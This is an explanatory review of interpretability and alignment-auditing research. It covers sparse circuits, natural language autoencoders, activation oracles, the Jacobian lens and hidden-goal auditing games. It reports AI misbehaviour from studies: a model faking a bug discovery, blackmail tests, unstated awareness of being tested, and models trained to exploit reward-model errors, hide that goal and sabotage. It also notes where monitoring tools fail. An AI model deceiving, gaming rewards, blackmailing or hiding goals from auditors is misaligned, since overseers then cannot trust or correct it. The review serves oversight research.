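The researchers added a switch to every neuron, every channel in an attention head and every connection point on the residual stream. Switching a part off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. A second training process then adjusted the switches but not the weights, to reduce both the number of parts switched on and the errors on the task. The researchers kept the smallest circuit whose loss on the task was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They did 256 pruning runs for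 each combination of model and task.

### How the model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. In Python, a string inside a function call might begin with `("` or `('`, and the model treats each pair of characters as one token. After the string's text, the model has to predict `")` or `')`.

1. In the first layer, one neuron acts as a quote detector, with a positive activation on both opening tokens. Another neuron records the type of quote, with a positive activation on `("` and a negative one on `('`.
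2. Much later, at the last token of the string, an attention head scores all the earlier tokens. The score depends only on the quote detector, so the opening quote scores high and everything else scores low.
3. The head copies the quote type from the token it attends to. A positive value raises the score of `")` and a negative value raises the score of `')`.

Attention turns scores into weights with an exponential function, so a token with a modest lead in score can get nearly all of the attention. If the opening quote scored 10 and 49 other tokens scored 0, the quote would get 99.8% of the attention.

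The circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the task, since it does the task almost perfectly with everything else fixed at its average value, and the full model fails when these few parts are removed. The two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to this circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have found the circuit by reading the weights, without knowing the task. Some of the parts also respond to other things in ordinary code, so the description is not perfect outside the task.

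### A mistake predicted from the circuit

Another task was to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

Averaging is a poor way to count opening brackets because the average depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one has 0.1. If the nested list continues to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05, so it looks flat. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Conversely, a code comment containing unmatched opening brackets made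 the model close a flat list with two brackets.

Both mistakes occurred in the full model, so pruning did not introduce the averaging. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. This suggests that they count in a similar way, although they could fail for other reasons.

The bracket circuit was harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers simplified the circuit by hand, removing components with another 1,217 connections. They doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task. They chose this circuit, the one for quotation marks and a third for the type of a variable because all three looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

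### Capability, readability and cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, so readability does not have to fall as models grow. But the researchers could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

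The computing power needed is a bigger obstacle. A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. At that rate, matching a training run that costs $100 million would cost $10 billion to $100 billion.

In theory a computer could skip the multiplications by zero, but AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations a second this way and about 60 trillion on its other circuits. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap, but they think even specially designed chips could not close it. They conclude that nobody is likely to build a frontier model with so few connections.

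### Bridges to an ordinary model

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense one that already exists. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model whose training was finished. Before each attention and neuron layer, a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back again. The training rewarded accurate conversion. It also rewarded hybrids of the two models for matching the dense model's predictions. In a hybrid, one model computes the early layers, a bridge converts its activations, and the other model computes the remaining layers.

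The researchers tested this on two tasks with four-layer models. In the first, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote. They found the number in the sparse model that recorded the quote type, changed it towards its value for a single quote, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second, the code ended in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line. Changing the corresponding number towards its value for `while True`, which should be followed by a colon, made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker.

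These results show that a readable number in the sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes it in the same steps. Two simple tasks are also little evidence of how often the method would work. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal, which would take less work than explaining everything a model does. An auditor would then have an explanation of the model's behaviour on that kind of text only.

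Under their other plan, which does not need bridges, they hope to train readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, list the circuit patterns that recur, and look for the same patterns in frontier models. Leo Gao writes in a forum post, also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, that fully interpreting even a model of that level could greatly help to develop a general theory of cognition.

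The plan depends on small and large models working alike. As preliminary evidence, the researchers found that sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly. But an arbitrary variable name would be hard for any model to predict, however it works. The rhyming experiments are a reason to doubt that small and large models work alike, since Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose its rhyme at the line break and the small open models did not. A readable small model would not reveal a method that only larger models use.

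Circuits for important decisions may also be far bigger. In a comment on Gao's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve many more than two neurons and two attention channels.

### Whether the small circuits are real

In February 2026, Drori repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple English stories (*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*). Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but Drori found that pruning could produce circuits that the model does not use.

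Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task. After a clause such as "when Leo went to the shop,", the right next word was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten parts.

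Another test used sentences with two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first one. In the examples used for pruning, the two people were always of opposite sex, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people were of the same sex, which shows that it did not rely on this shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences.

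Pruning searches a huge number of possible circuits for a small one that gives the right answers, so it can find one that does so by luck. Removing many parts at once can also make their effects cancel out by luck. A commenter on Drori's post suggests removing random or deliberately awkward subsets of the remaining parts instead, which would make such coincidences less likely.

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori's experiments also set removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which Drori thinks may give more faithful but larger circuits. The bracket circuit has better support than most because it led to correct predictions of new mistakes in the full model. The 16-fold difference is less secure because it comes entirely from pruning.

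Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "the token is `import` or `from`". A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

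About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 10% in Drori's passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. One neuron in OpenAI's model responded to numbers, and its nine input weights had separate rules, including ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to interpret, but 85% of the nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. Some of them may have a clear purpose that the rules could not describe, because the rules could refer only to particular tokens and their neighbours. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

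### Other readable designs

A developer can limit how many neurons are active instead of removing weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active on each token could contribute. Short descriptions of the model's neurons predicted with 87% accuracy which texts would activate them, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and an eighth as many neurons.

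Such a model can also be used to test interpretability tools, as Jonas and Kording recommended after their work on the microprocessor. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer and compared the directions these tools found with the real neurons' output directions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder averaged 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.47. Both tools started with the correct numbers of total and active features, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

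*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a much larger model with labelled concepts, trained by the AI company Guide Labs. It has about 8 billion weights. The company built a list of over 33,000 concepts, labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them, and trained the model to pass its final activations through a layer that represents those concepts. The score of each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from known concepts and a remainder, so a user can see which concepts raised the score and turn them up or down.

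Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In tests on smaller models, the concept layer reduced performance slightly. This loss did not grow with scale, and larger models predicted the concepts more accurately. But the layer sits between an ordinary transformer and the output, so it can show that a concept for danger contributed to a refusal, but not how the earlier layers decided that the request was dangerous. Some of the prediction also passes through the unlabelled remainder.

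Yan, Huang and colleagues start from a finished dense model in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026). They replace each table of weights with two mostly empty tables whose product is nearly the same. Each value passed between the two tables acts as a unit with few connections, which researchers can remove and test like a neuron. After replacing all 48 tables in GPT-2 small's layers and adjusting the remaining numbers, they got a loss of 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after training on about 140 times as much text. However, about 32% of the weights were nonzero here, far more than in OpenAI's sparsest models, and the researchers warn against assuming that each unit has one meaning.

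Nobody has published a readable model trained near frontier scale. The largest published readable model is Steerling-8B, and GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 22 times as many weights. Yan and colleagues tried their method on the larger Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one of its hundreds of weight tables.

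## Translating a model's internal state into words

Steerling-8B's developers trained named concepts into the model. The largest commercial models don't have these, and someone still has to work out what their features, graphs and neurons mean. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods for turning an activation directly into words. One trains a copy of the model to describe the activation in a few sentences, and the other lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. Anthropic has applied both to Claude Opus 4.6, including on transcripts from its pre-release audit of that model.

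### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it produces a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of active features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two copies of the model they were studying.

1. They record the residual stream for one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and rescale it to length 1.
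2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where one of the prompt's tokens would be. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and turns them back into a list of numbers.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between the rebuilt activation and the original.

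The reconstructor learns by ordinary training on that error. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of description that led to a small error. The researchers score the result the same way as the worm simulation, so a perfect copy scores 1 and guessing the average activation every time scores 0.

This objective does not require readable English, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also points out. Some early runs ended in garbled text even as the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read pieces of text and listed what a language model would need to be "thinking about" at the end of each. A penalty then kept the verbalizer from moving too far from this style. The score was 0.3 to 0.4 after this first step and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main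 training. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries must have introduced biases, which they did not study carefully.

Researchers tried the method on the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6. At the line break, before the model had written "rabbit", the description of its internal state referred to a verse about a rabbit who steals carrots. It also referred to a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that did not exist.

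### What the rebuilding score rewards

The description is under 500 tokens, so it has to be informative for the reconstructor to recover much of the activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model given only the description and ten possible continuations of the original text picked the right one 97 to 99% of the time.

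However, a claim can raise the score by helping the reconstructor even if the claim is false. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text was about Korean historical records, and the verbalizer named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. The name still points the reconstructor towards activations for Korean royal history, which is roughly the right area. Deleting false claims that were related to the text damaged the rebuilt activation more than deleting unrelated ones.

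Lek and colleagues measured how common such inventions are by splitting each description into separate claims and having a language model compare them with the text. In descriptions from the four released autoencoders, 76 to 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. For example, one text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames look a little like the right one, which may have been enough to earn a reward.

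These percentages probably overstate the errors, because a model can infer something its text does not state, and a correct description of that inference would count as unsupported. Still, a model had no reason to infer three different names for Jonn Hart.

More training does not seem to solve the problem. Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders, and as the rebuilding score rose, so did a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). In Anthropic's own runs on Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed about the same. The descriptions did become more informative in both studies.

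The score can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the reconstructor still has to give a single answer. If it guesses "right", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without any description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so writing "horizontal" doesn't improve the verbalizer's score.

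An alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing down the range of possible activations. It kept most of the gain in useful information, with a smaller rise in invented claims and fewer writing faults. It still does not check claims against the text, so it can reward false ones.

A high score for identifying activations is weak evidence that the descriptions are good. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, reported that its descriptions could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the training had worked, and that linear probes classified the same activations better.

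### Checking a claim about what a model is thinking

Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for a claim about what the model suspects or intends, which is usually what an auditor wants to know. The verbalizer is also a complete language model, so it might reason beyond what the activation contains and describe a thought the original model never had.

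Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew rules of thumb from the claims they could check. General themes were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were right more often than claims that appeared once. It is unknown whether these rules also hold for claims about a model's thoughts.

The two copies might also have developed a private code, in which the words carried information that the reconstructor could use but a human reader would miss. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The rebuilding score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

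Interventions are a stronger test. In the description of the couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to Opus 4.6's real activation at the line break. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd.

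The edit in this test might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's internal state at one token of the formula, then steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not name the answer, so it probably changed something the model used to reach its decision. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

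### Oracles that answer questions

An activation oracle is also a copy of the model that receives an activation in its prompt, but it answers a question instead of writing an open description. *Activation Oracles* (December 2025) reports oracles for Claude 3.5 Haiku and three open models, each trained on about a million examples. Training the oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on a single advanced chip. The main training of a natural language autoencoder for the much smaller Gemma 3 27B took 576 chip-hours (16 chips for a day and a half).

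The examples come with known answers. Some are about conversations in which the model had a hidden instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics. Others are yes-or-no classifications or require the oracle to predict the words before or after the activation. Researchers hope the oracle can then also answer questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether the model believes it is being tested.

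An oracle can recover the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. If it correctly reports that a user is angry, it may have inferred this from the user's words, not from any judgment the model made. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound, and also lists invented answers and vagueness as problems.

The wording of a question can also influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could move the scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the options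 reversed, because an oracle may favour the option it read last.

An open description is generated without a question that could hint at the answer, so a surprising claim in it is stronger evidence. But open descriptions are much slower to use. At about 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating five million tokens.

### The words a state leads to

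The Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), interprets an activation through its effect on what the model says later. It needs no training and no second model to do the interpreting.

Suppose that raising one number in a middle layer's residual stream by 0.01 raises the final score of the word "spider" by 0.03, a slope of 3. If the slope is 1 in another text, the average is 2. When that number is 1.5 on a new token, it contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 to the lens's score for "spider". The lens adds up these contributions from every number in the stream to score each word in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words are its output for that activation.

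A table of slopes like this is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues calculated one for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The average covers every pair of tokens $t$ and $t'$ in each of 1,000 texts, where $t'$ is $t$ or a later token. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its effect on the last layer, and the model's output weights convert this estimate into scores for words.

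Averaging across texts matters because the slope on a single text mixes a representation's general effect with effects specific to that text. In a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, for example, the model's representation of a spider pushes it towards "8". The same representation has other effects in other texts, and these tend to cancel out, leaving the general tendency to say "spider". An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and treats a middle layer as if it were the last one, which works poorly in earlier layers.

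### Swapping a word in the middle of a calculation

For the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gave "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then measured how far the activation pointed in the directions for "spider" and "ant", and swapped the two amounts. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

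The researchers repeated the test on 50 prompts that required an unstated middle step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement on 54% of the prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For one calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens gave 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

Swaps like the animal one took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answers, as expected if the model identifies the animal and then looks up the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" already contained some "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both kinds of swap should start to work at the same depth. Neel Nanda, who wrote *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* at the company's request, found this evidence convincing. He and two students also reproduced some of the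 results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

The most informative test measured how much of a concept the lens captures. For each middle step, such as "China", the researchers found a direction without using the lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied the same concept. They split this direction into two parts, a combination of up to 25 of the lens's word directions and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variation. Swapping the first part alone changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder changed it on 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the first part fixed, so that the swap could not affect it, the answer changed on only 6%.

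For these prompts, the small part of the activation that can be expressed in words carried most of the model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues compare this part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available across the brain. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

### What stays outside the readable part

About 25 words are active at one time, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The lens produces almost no readable output in the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know whether this comes from the model or from a limit of the lens.

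Some behaviour does not depend on this part. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens's directions. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of about the same length and broke its own lines in the right place. No number appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the lens's directions had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the numbers appeared and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

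Removing the ten strongest word directions at every token also affected some tasks more than others. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. Performance in mathematics fell less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately.

This matters for safety because a harmful habit could become as automatic as breaking a line. Gurnee and colleagues say that misbehaviour reinforced often enough in training might bypass the part the lens can read, and they do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model. The lens is also limited to concepts named by a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, can appear only as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". A list containing "spider",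 "legs" and "eight" also does not show how the three are related.

The choice of vocabulary affects what researchers can find. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens, and Nanda and his students noticed that tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared after ambiguous text, such as an unexpected line break in what had seemed to be prose. Suppressing these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. The researchers regard this finding as preliminary.

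*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calculates which directions the lens favours. Roughly, they are those along which a small change grows as it passes through the network and has a consistent effect at different places in the text. The lens could therefore miss a concept that the model uses differently in each context. Model size may also affect how well the lens works. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes a small test in which the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers examined.

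In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version called the J++ lens. The original gives every token in its sample the same weight, so tokens with very noisy slopes distort the average. The new version clusters the activations at each layer, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also filters out words that appear for no good reason. It still produces one table per layer, and in Anthropic's tests it found the middle steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) had proposed a similar idea in August, keeping only the slopes between the pairs of tokens with the largest effects.

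The J++ lens also changes how the slopes are calculated, as another variant, the R-lens, does. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, this gives cleaner readings in early layers.

### What the tools found in Claude Opus 4.6

During training, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five such transcripts, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned any other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. They searched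 the training data and found some. These examples are strong confirmation because they are evidence that does not depend on the descriptions.

In another case, concerning honesty, the researchers had Opus 4.6 do a sum using a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends with 91" already active on the question. References to deception appeared only where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

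The Jacobian lens gave a more alarming reading of a similar transcript. It produced the word "hiding" when the model called the tool, before any wrong result had come back. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool use as private. Someone who saw only the word could easily have thought the model was planning to hide something.

In a third transcript, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

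The autoencoder also provided evidence that Opus 4.6 can treat a situation as a test without saying so. In an Anthropic test of whether the model will resort to blackmail, it learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail him and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's description of one of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

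To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model judge whether any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of a test. The judge agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. The team used this method on 16 evaluations and compared the results with the tested model's own statements.

| | Descriptions showed awareness | Model stated awareness |
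|---|---|---|
| Evaluations where the rate was above 5% | 10 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic | 2 of 50 sessions | not reported |

In seven of the ten evaluations, the model did not mention a test in any transcript. Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations.

One flagged description is enough to mark a transcript, so if the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would mark about 5% of transcripts by mistake. The comparison with ordinary sessions, which went through the same procedure, is therefore more informative than any single rate.

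Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed the conditions in ways that should make it more or less suspicious that it was being tested. They first compared evaluations with ordinary use. Next, they measured how the model's activations differed between a prompt stating that it was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement, then added this difference to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. Measured awareness rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

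These checks support the direction of the measurements but not their size. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time. In the blackmail evaluation, the method found less awareness than the model had stated, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the model's explicit statements did not mention a test.

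Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test would be simpler, but it could then reconsider the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed, and it might not answer honestly. The descriptions may also help with problems other than test awareness, since automated auditors with access to them did better at finding a goal researchers had planted in a model.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect its behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 said in 71% of its responses that it was being tested, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180 responses. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens's directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", explicit mentions of a test fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 responses. It still refused on ethical grounds in most of the others.

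Nanda thinks this experiment is less reliable than the swaps in multi-step questions. Removing those directions may simply stop the model from writing words like "fake", and the absence of those words may change its later reasoning. He considers the lens good for suggesting explanations but weaker for confirming them, and expects it to produce false positives. A commenter on his review tested the lens on a model that secretly followed hints. It scored 0.746 at detecting this, compared with 0.690 for a program that only counted words, a smaller gain than the commenter had required in advance.

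Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens's measure of test awareness with the autoencoder's. Nanda regards the agreement between the two measures as some support for both, but he expects them to be correlated anyway because both rely on how the model represents words. If the lens indicated that the model was aware of a test it had not mentioned, he would become moderately more confident that the model was aware of it.

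## Finding a goal that was planted on purpose

Nobody knows what Claude Opus 4.6 suspected during its tests, so nobody can say how often the descriptions of its activations were right. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking people who don't know the goal to find it. Because the researchers know the goal, they can count how often a method finds it.

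### A model that exploits its grader's mistakes

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model can learn to exploit them. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit such mistakes for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025.

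In the first stage of training, the model read invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, but one was disliking advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a monthly review of research papers, the model then acted on the other five as well. This is evidence that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, since 47 separate habits would not have produced the other five.

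### Four teams

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the goal, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

Two of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders and quickly found features related to reward models' preferences. The third had no autoencoder, and its success did not depend on reading activations. It wrote the opening of the model's reply as private notes about what not to mention, and the model's continuation revealed the goal.

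The other two are less clear than they look, because the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that automated auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on such documents but failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder in the original audit may therefore have worked mainly as an indirect way of searching the training data. The audit is good evidence that people with the weights and the data can find such a goal, but weak evidence that they could read it from the activations alone.

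### Withholding the training data

A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic published *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which reports that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data found the goal in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%, about the chance that at least one of four independent runs would find the goal.

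In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the game to test natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. They trained these and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original experiment. To win, it had to discover that the audited model had learned about reward models' biases and was exploiting them; finding the odd habits was not enough. The table combines their results with the success rates in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

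| Training data the auditor could search | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 12–15% with natural language autoencoders, under 3% without them |
| All of it | Natural language autoencoders raised the success rate, sparse autoencoders did not |
| Only the first stage, with the invented documents | Searching worked well, and natural language autoencoders did not help |

In a typical successful run without the training data, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations throughout its answer. In some of these, the chocolate was described as a case of known reward model bias.

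Auditors did better with only the first-stage data than with all of it. Those with all of it seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched the data from those stages and missed the Oxford documents.

The rate of 12% supports only the conclusion that the activations contained information about the goal, and that a tool could sometimes extract it without the auditor seeing the training data. The tool had some help because it started as a copy of the model under investigation and so had already learned from the invented documents. An auditor of a real model could also start with a copy. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on this model had found a feature for reward model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced explanations that mentioned individual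 habits but never reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would not know which layer to choose.

The 12% is also the success rate of repeated attempts to find one goal in one model. The share of all hidden goals that the method would find could be much higher or lower. The experiment didn't include any models without a hidden goal, so it didn't measure the false alarm rate.

### Comparing internal tools with prompting

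Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of targets in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or arguing against AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses, and only one had to be right.

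With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools had another model write many varied prompts, without looking inside the model being tested, and their success rate was above 50%. Tools that did look inside the model gave mixed results and helped mainly with the easier models. The best of these was the activation oracle, which in one group of models raised the success rate for the behaviour about AI regulation from 0% to 88%.

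The weakness came partly from the agent. Some internal tools reliably produced the right clue when the researchers tested them alone, but the agent often used a tool only five to ten times before returning to conversation, or could not tell which of many features mattered. A better auditor might get more out of the same tools.

Other comparisons suggest that the advantage of internal tools depends on what the model hides and how well:

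- *Pando* (2026) found that when a model explains its own behaviour accurately, asking it works at least as well as any internal method.
- *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer medical questions. Three internal tools all helped an auditor to find a bias about race, but one of them, steering, made a bias about age harder to find.
- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person work with an automated auditor. Together they identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing.

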